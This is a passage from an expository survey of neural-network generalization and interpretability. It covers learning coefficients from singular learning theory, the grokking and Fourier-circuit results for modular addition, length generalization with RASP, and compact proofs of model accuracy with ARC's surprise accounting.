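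The learning coefficient λ describes this rate. For a small tolerance ε, apart from logarithmic factors,

volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum ≈ constant × ε^λ

In a regular model with d weights, the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2, which is 1 for two weights. For the loss (w₁w₂)², λ is 1/2, because the loss stays at zero along the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. In singular models, λ is at most d/2 and can be much smaller.

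### Free energy and prediction

Watanabe's main formula concerns a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on the prior and on how well it predicts the training data. The free energy measures how badly the model as a whole accounts for n examples. It is minus the logarithm of the average, over the prior, of e^(−n × loss). For large n,

free energy ≈ n·L + λ log n

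where L is the lowest average loss and the logarithm is natural. The reason is that a setting whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contributes almost nothing to the average. The remaining settings have a volume of about (1/n)^λ and each contributes about e^(−nL). Multiplying these and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

The same formula can compare two regions of weights, and the region with the lower free energy gets more of the posterior probability. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.28 and λ = 40. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 369 and 556, so the simpler region has more posterior probability, although it fits the data worse. Beyond about 14,000 examples, the second region's better fit outweighs its greater complexity. What the learner has learned can therefore change suddenly as data accumulate.

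The coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Its expected loss on the next example is the expected increase in free energy from n examples to n + 1. Under Watanabe's technical conditions, this is approximately

expected loss on a new example ≈ L + λ/n

With 10,000 examples, a regular model with 1,000 weights has a loss per example 0.05 higher than the best weights would give. For a singular model with the same number of weights and a λ of 50, the difference is only 0.005. These figures are averages for large samples rather than bounds that hold with high probability, but they explain how a model with many weights can behave as if it had few.

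### Estimating the coefficient of one network

Training produces one particular set of weights, which may not be the best anywhere in the space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore define λ using only the weights near the trained solution w\*. They estimate it by wandering around w\* with small training steps and added noise, while a penalty keeps the sampled weights close by. The estimate is

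λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average training loss of the sampled weights − training loss at w\*)

If the loss is bowl-shaped around the trained weights, each weight adds about (ln n)/(2n) to the average loss, where n is the number of examples, so the estimate for d weights is d/2. A weight that can change without affecting the loss adds nothing. With 10,000 examples, an average loss increase of 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.05 × 10,000 / ln(10,000), or about 54.

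Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the exact value is known from theory. For ordinary networks, the exact value is usually not available for comparison. Estimates also depend on the step size and penalty strength, so comparisons between estimates made with the same settings are more reliable than single estimates.

### Attention heads and susceptibilities

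Researchers in developmental interpretability use these estimates to follow how structure forms during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the coefficient in a two-layer language model and divides training into stages at the points where the coefficient leveled off. In successive stages, the model learned which words commonly follow each other, then longer common phrases, and later formed the induction heads that continue repeated patterns.

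The coefficient of the whole network doesn't show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) calculates it while varying the weights of only one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. The paper also calculates it on particular kinds of data, such as computer code, instead of the general training text. Heads with similar functions had similar coefficient curves over the course of training. The curves helped separate induction heads from heads that had memorized common phrases, and led to the discovery of a previously unknown circuit for such phrases.

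Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied how a component responds to a change in the data. Slightly more legal writing in the training text, for example, would change the shape of the loss around the trained weights, and a head's susceptibility measures how much its expected loss would change as a result. Measuring this doesn't require retraining the model, because for a small change the susceptibility depends on how two losses vary together across weights already sampled. The researchers arranged the responses of many heads to many kinds of text in a table, and a few patterns accounted for much of it. In a model with 3 million weights, these patterns separated induction heads from phrase-memorizing heads. The researchers could also divide each response into contributions from individual tokens.

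### The coefficient as a code length

A small coefficient should make a network easier to compress. To specify weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, one only has to identify the low-loss region, which takes roughly

λ log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant

Halving the tolerance therefore adds λ bits. For the two-weight examples above and a tolerance of 0.0001, the cross takes about 4 bits and the circle about 14. The number of bits is also the PAC-Bayes divergence for a posterior that spreads over the region in proportion to the prior, so in both theories complexity is lower when many nearby weights work equally well. But λ is only the rate at which the volume shrinks, and computing a bound also requires the volume itself.

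Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested the connection in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by compressing Pythia language models, using weight rounding and other methods. The amount of compression the models tolerated correlated closely with their estimated coefficients, and for some methods the relationship was roughly linear.

### Does gradient descent care about volume?

Watanabe's formulas describe Bayesian learners, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss from one starting point. Gradient descent doesn't compare the volumes of distant regions, and it may never reach the region to which a Bayesian learner would assign the most probability. So the formula λ/n doesn't automatically apply to networks trained this way.

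One reply is that the local coefficient describes the shape of the loss around a set of weights, however training reached them. This justifies measuring it but not using it to predict generalization. There is also some evidence that gradient descent and Bayesian learning behave alike. Mingard and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, found that the functions gradient descent reached most often were largely those with the highest Bayesian posterior probability. In a tiny network whose possible solutions could be listed, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that both kinds of learning moved from simple solutions with high loss to more complex ones with lower loss. These results make the Bayesian theory a reasonable guide, but they come from small problems and don't prove that it holds for a large language model.

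Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher and one of Mingard's co-authors, raised a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He doesn't think the theory explains generalization in neural networks, because it doesn't explain why they favor functions that suit real problems. The learning coefficient λ depends on how weights correspond to functions, much as a code length depends on the code. Suppose a model can add a highly irregular term, multiplied by 1 + w³, to its predictions. If fitting the data requires the full term, the best weight is w = 0, the loss near it is proportional to w⁶, and λ is 1/6. If fitting the data requires leaving the term out, the best weight is w = −1 and λ is 1/2. The irregular function has the lower λ, so it counts as simpler.

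Defenders can fairly answer that engineers don't build networks this way and λ can be measured for the architectures they do use. But the explanation then relies on a fact about those architectures and the data, and the theory doesn't supply that fact. Compression bounds similarly take the network's compressed size as given.

The main difficulty for interpretability is that a coefficient of 54 doesn't show what a network computes. Two heads that do entirely different things can have the same value. Refined coefficients and susceptibilities partly address this by showing which components respond to which data, which can lead researchers to a circuit they would otherwise have missed. But Wang and colleagues still had to examine what the heads did before they could call one group induction heads.

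## Cases in which a known mechanism accounts for generalization

Some researchers have asked whether what they found inside a network explains its success on new data. The clearest positive answers come from small tasks with exact rules, such as addition. An early test on image classifiers was mostly negative.

### Readable units in image classifiers

Some units in an image classifier respond mainly to one category, such as cats, and researchers often presented these units as evidence of what the network had learned. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on them. They scored each unit as follows, where m is its average activity on its favorite category and r its average on all the others:

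selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit whose average activity is 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1. To measure a unit's importance, Morcos and colleagues fixed its activity at zero and recorded how much the test loss rose.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a network for MNIST digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Selective units were no more important in an ImageNet network either.

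In the same study, Morcos and colleagues did find an internal property that tracked generalization, which was robustness to switching off units. They switched off more and more units in random order and measured how fast the training accuracy fell. It fell faster in networks that had memorized random labels. They also trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks on the true labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalized best lost accuracy more slowly than the five that generalized worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between this robustness and test accuracy was 0.914.

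Morcos and colleagues expected networks that memorize labels to be less robust to damage, for a reason that resembles the compression argument. Memorized labels take a longer description, so they should occupy more of the network, which makes random damage more likely to hit something that matters. But measuring robustness to damage doesn't reveal what any unit does. Selectivity partly describes what a unit does, but it failed to predict the unit's importance. Morcos and colleagues did not test units that respond to features such as fur or wheels, and they acknowledge that their result might not extend to such units. A mechanism may also involve many units, none of which can be interpreted alone.

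### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 113, the sum of 60 and 70 is 130, which wraps around to 17. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, first learned all their training examples on tasks like this but failed on others. After much more training, they suddenly began to get the others right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking".

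Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of whole numbers below 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 60 comes after 59. Its training accuracy soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

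The trained network uses the following algorithm, in which k is a whole number called the frequency:

1. It turns each input into an angle on a circle, 2πka/113 for the number a, and stores the angle's sine and cosine.
2. It combines these values, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). It adds up the results for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

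The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other answer. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change which answer scores highest. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 hidden neurons with trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing all frequencies except the five key ones from the output scores cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing.

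### What happens before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for early versions of it during training. Their restricted loss measures how well the network does using only the five key frequencies. Their excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs without those frequencies, which shows how much it still relies on memorization.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
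|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The Fourier circuit forms gradually while the test results do not improve. They improve suddenly later, when the network discards what it memorized. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, seems to drive both changes, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs. The network did not grok without some form of regularization. With enough training data, the delay before generalization disappeared.

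This is a good explanation of one training run, but researchers had to find the five frequencies in the finished network before they could look for them in earlier versions. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures usually have this limitation. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

A related account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues did make predictions. A circuit that memorizes needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, whereas a circuit that adds correctly does not. Memorizing should therefore require smaller weights than adding when the sample is below some critical size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned to add would go back to memorizing if its training continued on a small enough sample, and that samples near the critical size would produce partial generalization. Barez and colleagues report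 that experiments confirmed both predictions. Varma and colleagues thus used a claim about mechanisms to predict the effect of sample size, the quantity that generalization theorists care about, though they did not prove a theorem.

### Why the network uses waves

Many different networks could add correctly, so the discovery of the Fourier circuit raised the question of why training produces that circuit. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, answer it using the margin, a quantity that theorists had mostly used to study generalization. The margin is the smallest amount, across all pairs of numbers to be added, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin, so the researchers compare networks whose weights have the same total size.

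They study a simpler network than Nanda's, with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden neuron adds a weight u for the first number to a weight v for the second, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by an output weight w for each possible answer. Squaring produces the product of u and v, which the trigonometric identities require. If the layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, then in any network with the largest possible margin

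- the weights u, v and w of each neuron are cosine waves of a single frequency, and
- every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The proof first averages the margin over all pairs and all wrong answers. A neuron's contribution to this average is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of one frequency in u, v and w. If a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength is 1/√2 of what it would be with one frequency. Each product of three strengths is then about 35% as large, and the two together reach only 71%. Concentrating the weights on one frequency therefore gives a larger contribution. Morwani and colleagues then construct a network from such neurons in which every pair has the same margin, so no pair falls below the average.

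This explains the shape of the waves well, and trained networks of this kind came close to the predicted margin. It doesn't explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on only five frequencies, since the theorem requires all 56. The result also depends on neurons that square their inputs and on a particular way of measuring weight size. When Morwani and colleagues used the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, the waves were only nearly pure. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized ReLU networks built from square waves can also add with perfect accuracy as their width grows without limit, so the task doesn't require smooth cosines.

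More importantly, the theorem is about networks that maximize the margin over all p² pairs. A network with a positive margin on every pair already gets every answer right, so the theorem can't explain how a network trained on 30% of the pairs learns the rest. It also doesn't show that gradient descent will reach the maximum-margin solution. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) says more about training, with a theory in which a two-layer network acquires Fourier features one step at a time, but it describes the precise reason these features emerge as an open question.

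### How many pairs the network needs

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about learning from part of the table. The paper uses the same squaring network, taken from Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), and compares two periods of training.

Early in training, a wide network's weights change so little that the network behaves like a kernel method. A kernel method uses a measure of similarity between inputs that is fixed without using the labels, and it predicts from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network in this regime can fit its training data but can't add accurately unless it is trained on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples.

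The reason is the task's symmetry. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network, so renaming them all would not affect how well it learns. But renaming can turn the addition table into a huge variety of other tables. With n training examples, a kernel method can only combine n fixed functions, and these can't approximate so many tables unless n is very large.

Later in training, the network leaves this regime and learns new features. Mohamadi and colleagues show that it then needs far fewer examples, provided that it fits them without any large weights. Their complexity measure is the size of the largest single weight, known as the ℓ∞ norm, which the popular training method Adam tends to keep small. When the network has to choose one of p answers, the theorem needs about

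p^(5/3) of the p² pairs

ignoring constants and logarithms. If p is eight times larger, the required share of the table falls by half, whereas the kernel regime still requires a constant share. For this version of the task the proof uses a PAC-Bayes bound, with a condition on the margin relative to the largest weight. For a version in which the network judges whether a + b = c for a given triple, the proof uses Rademacher complexity.

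The experiments fit this account. The network's kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights reduced the delay and could remove it.

In this argument, the Fourier circuit shows that the theorem's condition can be met, because a network made of cosine waves can add without any large weights. A bound for networks with small weights would be useless if none of them could do the task. But the bound contains no frequencies or angles, so it would give the same guarantee to a network that used a different mechanism, as long as it fitted the training pairs equally well and its weights were as small. Applying the theorem therefore doesn't require reading the circuit, nor does reading it make the bound tighter.

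### Short programs and long inputs

In modular addition, the test pairs come from the same table as the training pairs. Length generalization is harder because a network trained on short inputs has to handle longer ones. The distribution changes, so the usual bounds don't apply, and knowing the mechanism might be more useful. If the network uses a rule that works at every length, it should handle the longer inputs too.

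In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language for describing such rules. Its operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Some apply the same function separately at every position. Others select positions that satisfy a condition and combine or count their contents, much as an attention head does. A program to count the 1s in a string selects every position that holds a 1 and counts them, whether the string has ten symbols or a thousand.

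In 2023 Hattie Zhou, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task at all lengths and the training data is varied enough to rule out even simpler shortcuts. Their copying experiments fit the conjecture, since transformers learned to copy longer strings only when no symbol appeared twice. To copy "CAT", a network that has just written "A" can find the "A" in the original and write the letter after it, as an induction head does. This doesn't work for "BANANA", because an "A" may come before "N" or at the end.

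The choice of language matters a great deal. In full RASP, a very short program can test whether a string has an even number of 1s by counting them and checking whether the total is even, yet transformers fail to extend this task to longer strings. Zhou, Nakkiran and colleagues therefore used a restricted version, RASP-L, which limits arithmetic and leaves no obvious short program for the task. The restriction is a reasonable attempt to describe what transformers learn easily, but it makes the conjecture depend partly on operations chosen with transformers' known behavior in mind.

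Simplicity can also be measured by the number of states in a finite automaton. The automaton that checks for an even number of 1s has two. By a classical theorem, two automata with at most s states that agree on every string of up to 2s − 2 symbols agree on all strings. A learner that always chose the smallest automaton consistent with its data could therefore learn this rule for every length from the strings of up to two symbols. The same rule is trivial for this learner and very hard for another, so a short description predicts generalization only if it is written in a language that suits the learner.

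*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), by Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues, supplied proofs for an idealized learner that chooses the simplest transformer that is correct on short inputs, under a particular measure of simplicity. If a task has a program in C-RASP, a RASP variant based on counting positions and comparing the counts, then once the training inputs are long enough, this learner is also correct on inputs twice as long. The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and real training may not find the simplest transformer. But the framework correctly predicts whether transformers generalize to longer inputs on many tasks, including the two kinds of copying.

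An operation that takes one line in a formal language, such as counting, can still be hard for a particular transformer to learn. Yingshan Chang and Yonatan Bisk reported in 2024 that transformers could count beyond the range they had trained on only with suitable position encodings, while older recurrent networks did so easily.

### Predicting failures from the inside

These studies begin with a program that a person wrote. Nobody knows the program a large language model uses, but researchers can still check whether its internal processing is consistent across similar problems. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses this consistency to predict where a model will do well. Its main case is addition by Gemma-2-2b, a model with two billion parameters.

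Sun divides the problems into 64 groups according to the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each group, he removes each of the model's more than 79,000 internal connections in turn and ranks them by the effect on its performance. He then compares the rankings across groups. The groups form about five clusters at his chosen rank-correlation cut-off of 0.6. Problems with a longer first number fall in a different cluster from those with a longer second number.

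A person who understands addition knows that order doesn't matter, but the rankings suggest that this model treats the two orders differently. In tests with 1,000 problems per group, it was also generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

Sun describes this as a potential causal link, and the evidence is a correlation in one model. A simpler possibility is that the ranking looks different because the performance is poor. If the model already fails on a group of problems, removing connections may change its score in small and irregular ways. The method shows which connections matter, which could help in choosing what to test, but it doesn't show how the model adds and can't certify an error rate.

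In another 2025 study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li, Naomi Saphra and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task that several rules could solve. The networks behaved alike on inputs from the training distribution but followed different rules on inputs from a new distribution. Networks whose attention showed a hierarchical pattern on the training distribution were likely to follow a hierarchical rule on the new one.

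This prediction held even when the network didn't use the pattern to carry out the rule, as removing the pattern showed. The pattern may develop alongside the real mechanism without being part of it. An internal property can therefore be useful for prediction even if it isn't the correct explanation.

### A bound from a hand-built transformer

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, May 2026) puts a mechanism into a generalization bound, though not the mechanism that the trained network uses. The paper considers functions of T inputs, each 0 or 1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parity checks, each of which tests whether an even number of certain inputs are 1. The function's degree is the number of inputs in its largest check, and its sparsity is the number of checks in the sum.

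Lintilhac and Shaikh design a transformer by hand to compute these functions. Its first attention layer averages the inputs that belong to each check. The next layer turns each average into "even" or "odd", and the second attention layer computes the correctly weighted sum of the results. Because they know every weight in the transformer, they can put upper limits on the total size of the weights and on the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it curves upward around those weights).

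They then assume that training finds a network that fits the data and is no worse than the hand-built one on either measure. Under this assumption, a PAC-Bayes bound for the hand-built network also covers the trained one, so they don't need to know the trained weights. The bound's main sharpness term grows in proportion to the sparsity and to the cube of the degree. The measured generalization gap also grew faster than linearly with the degree.

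The assumption does not follow from the theorem, but it held in their tests, where the trained networks had weights and sharpness about a hundred times smaller. A greater weakness is that, for 20 inputs and ten checks of two inputs each, the full bound becomes useful only with about two billion examples, although only 1,048,576 combinations of those inputs are possible. A second version is useful at 8,192 examples, but it replaces part of the proof with a measurement on the hand-built network, so it is a good estimate under stated assumptions rather than a full mathematical guarantee.

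Lintilhac and Shaikh also looked inside trained networks, using a simplified design with just over 1,000 parameters. In one network, some attention weights clearly picked out the right groups of inputs, and the next layer's output seemed to rise and fall in cycles, as in the hand-built version. But they call these experiments illustrative and write that "close matches like this are rare." Their bound holds even without a close match because it needs only a comparison of sharpness and weight size, so it gives no evidence about how the trained network computes its answers.

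Their analysis of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, comes closer to the earlier work on length. To find whether a string of 20 symbols has an even number of 1s, a model can keep a running answer and update it one symbol at a time, so each step involves only two inputs. The bound on the error then grows in proportion to the length, while the bound for answering in a single step grows exponentially. These are upper limits rather than measured error rates, but the comparison agrees with the common finding that written steps help transformers with such tasks. Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest that other researchers could derive bounds for different tasks in the same way, starting from a RASP program and building the matching transformer.

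### Tasks with known answers

Apart from the language model, the successful cases involve small tasks for which researchers already knew a correct algorithm, which made the mechanisms much easier to recognize. Nanda and colleagues could identify sines and cosines as parts of an addition algorithm because they knew that the network was adding. They could also run the network on all 12,769 input pairs, as some of their tests did. Testing every input measures the network's error exactly, so a bound is unnecessary.

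When the answer is known, it is also too easy to choose a small hypothesis class. Every choice of frequencies in the Fourier circuit gives the same sums, so a class that contained only such circuits for p = 113 would contain a single function. This class would have an excellent generalization bound, but a researcher could choose it before seeing the data only if they already knew that the task was addition. Nobody has a comparable formula for photographs or ordinary text.

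Physicists learned a great deal from the hydrogen atom because they could solve its equations, and Simon and colleagues defend simple models of learning on similar grounds. But they also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Modular addition is such a case, so its clean results may be a poor guide to larger models, even if the methods that produced them are useful.

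Some evidence suggests that the mechanism also occurs outside toy networks. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites studies that found similar Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic. But finding those features doesn't establish that a model adds reliably. Gemma-2-2b can have trouble with a sum because the longer number comes second. The complete Fourier algorithm would not make this error, since it treats the two numbers alike.

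## Explanations scored by proofs and by code length

Altering a network, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition, can test whether an explanation is faithful, but it doesn't measure how much simpler the explanation is than the network. Since 2024, several groups have proposed scores that reward an explanation for being both accurate and short. Some use the length of a proof, and others use code length in bits.

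### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues argue that a good explanation of a network should lead to a short proof that the network is accurate. Anyone can prove, without looking at a network, that its accuracy is at least 0%. Running it on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this may take far too long. Running it on half of the inputs takes half as long and can guarantee at most 50%. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a lower bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation.

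Each proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a lower limit on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this limit is valid whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross explains in the podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) that only the time needed to check a proof counts, not the time spent studying the network to find it.

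The program simplifies the network in the way the explanation suggests, then allows for everything the explanation leaves out. Because a proof must cover every possibility, it has to assume that the omitted parts do the most harm possible.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of them from different random starting points, using 384,000 of the 16.8 million possible sequences. Their average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

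The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1, so in the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, nearly all of it goes to 50.

The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. The worst cases for an average lie at the extremes, so the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number matters because the network gives its answer at that position. For the sequence (12, 50, 7, 30), the simplified sequences include (12, 50, 12, 30) and (7, 50, 7, 30). If the network answers 50 on all the simplified sequences, it also answers 50 on the original. There are only about 87,000 combinations of three such numbers, and the program saves more work by multiplying the weight matrices once and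 reusing the results.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, attention hardly depends on the last number, so the program can consider numbers two at a time and find the worst case for each part of the network separately. But these worst cases may contradict each other. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which gives the correct answer of zero in this example.

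The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| What the program checks | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two numbers at a time, with averages moved | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the shorter kind. The savings grow with the length of the input. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every case would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The three-number proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4%.

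Among proofs of the same type, better explanations led to tighter guarantees. One simplification treats the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to. The more accurately this described a network, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be, although this accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the type of proof with the clearest trend. Across all types of proof, however, those that use more understanding are shorter but give looser guarantees. Proof length and guaranteed accuracy therefore have to be considered together, and the method does not determine whether a proof that guarantees 95% accuracy in 34 million operations is better than one that guarantees 70% in 2 million.

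### Errors without structure

The guarantees weaken mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. In these networks, the attention scores come from a product of four weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the small numbers left over looked like random noise.

In the network Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. That is harmless, because raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. A method that does part of the multiplication guarantees that the change is less than 8. The method that needs the least computation guarantees only that it is below about 97, which is the effect of a difference of nearly 14 between two numbers. When they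 switched to that method for this part of the proof, the guaranteed accuracy fell from about 64% to 29%.

The easily computed limit is so loose because it assumes that none of the errors cancel. A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs usually total about 1 in either direction, but they could total 10. To rule that out, the program has to check how the errors combine, and there may be no short description of why they cancel. In a network with many layers, this problem would recur at each step.

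In the interview with Filan, Gross calls randomness the biggest obstacle to longer-term progress, though not a fundamental one. One of his projects fine-tunes networks to remove noise that has no function, but this can't remove noise that comes from circuits that do useful work elsewhere in the network. For that noise, he thinks researchers might have to rearrange the network so that parts that avoid interfering by chance have a systematic reason not to interfere.

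### A guarantee without a sample

Gross and colleagues describe their results as generalization bounds, but unlike the bounds of learning theory, their proofs don't use the training error. They bound the risk of one fixed set of weights on a specified distribution, in which every sequence is equally likely. They need no confidence level because they don't infer anything about a population from a sample. The proofs would work equally well for weights typed in by hand, so they can't explain why training on about 2% of the sequences produced a network that is right on nearly all of them.

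A held-out test on 10,000 sequences is also more practical for estimating accuracy, with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The proof, however, gives certainty and can be adapted to other distributions. The program bounds the error separately for each group of inputs, so researchers can reweight the groups to get a new guarantee. This guarantee may be poor if the new distribution favors inputs on which the proof is weak.

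The method also requires a precise definition of the possible inputs and the right answers. Both are easy to state for sequences of four numbers, but not for photographs.

### A test of rival explanations

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare different explanations of the same kind of network. The task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs.

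Two earlier papers disagreed about how networks do this. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues claimed that a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that neurons instead detect sets of rearrangements, such as all that move the second object to the fourth position.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed. The neurons in a circuit are built from a small set of vectors, and each rearrangement only changes the order of these vectors. In the simplest case, the vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. An idealized network with this structure treats all 14,400 pairs alike, so its score for the right answer exceeds the next-highest score by the same margin on every pair, and a single calculation gives this margin. The program then calculates a limit on how far the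 real network's scores can differ from the idealized network's. If the difference on a pair is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right on that pair.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 trained networks. Checking every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed that the networks were perfectly accurate. The proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4% on accuracy. The proof they built from Stander's explanation gave a lower bound of 0% for every network.

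The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. By examining the failures, Wu and colleagues found that their explanation didn't fit many of these networks. In some, a vector that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied, and in others the circuit lacked some of the expected neurons. For the 55 networks without either defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That average is high partly because they looked for the defects in networks on which the proof had failed.

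Experiments that alter a network were less revealing here. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit, and got results in the same direction as before. A tight guarantee is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention of this kind, but a loose guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. Stander's observations about individual neurons were correct for all the networks, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have used needlessly pessimistic assumptions in their proof to turn those observations into a guarantee.

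### Counting surprise instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on the largest-number task, but it doubts that anyone will be able to prove such guarantees for large networks. In a post released with the first version of the paper, ARC argues that the usual notion of proof is too strict because proving that something has no structure is very hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, since the digits seem random, but nobody has proved it.

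ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no structure except where someone has pointed it out. They give a best estimate, which can change when someone finds more structure. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote one for the largest-number network. It roughly follows the three-number proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were, but they aren't guaranteed.

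To score such explanations, ARC uses a method called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior, given the explanation

The first term counts the features of the network that the explanation relies on but does not explain. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be if everything else were random. These terms correspond to proof length and the tightness of the guarantee, but both are measured in bits, so one can add them.

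ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin flip, this would be a 256-bit coincidence.

| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Behavior (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
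| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
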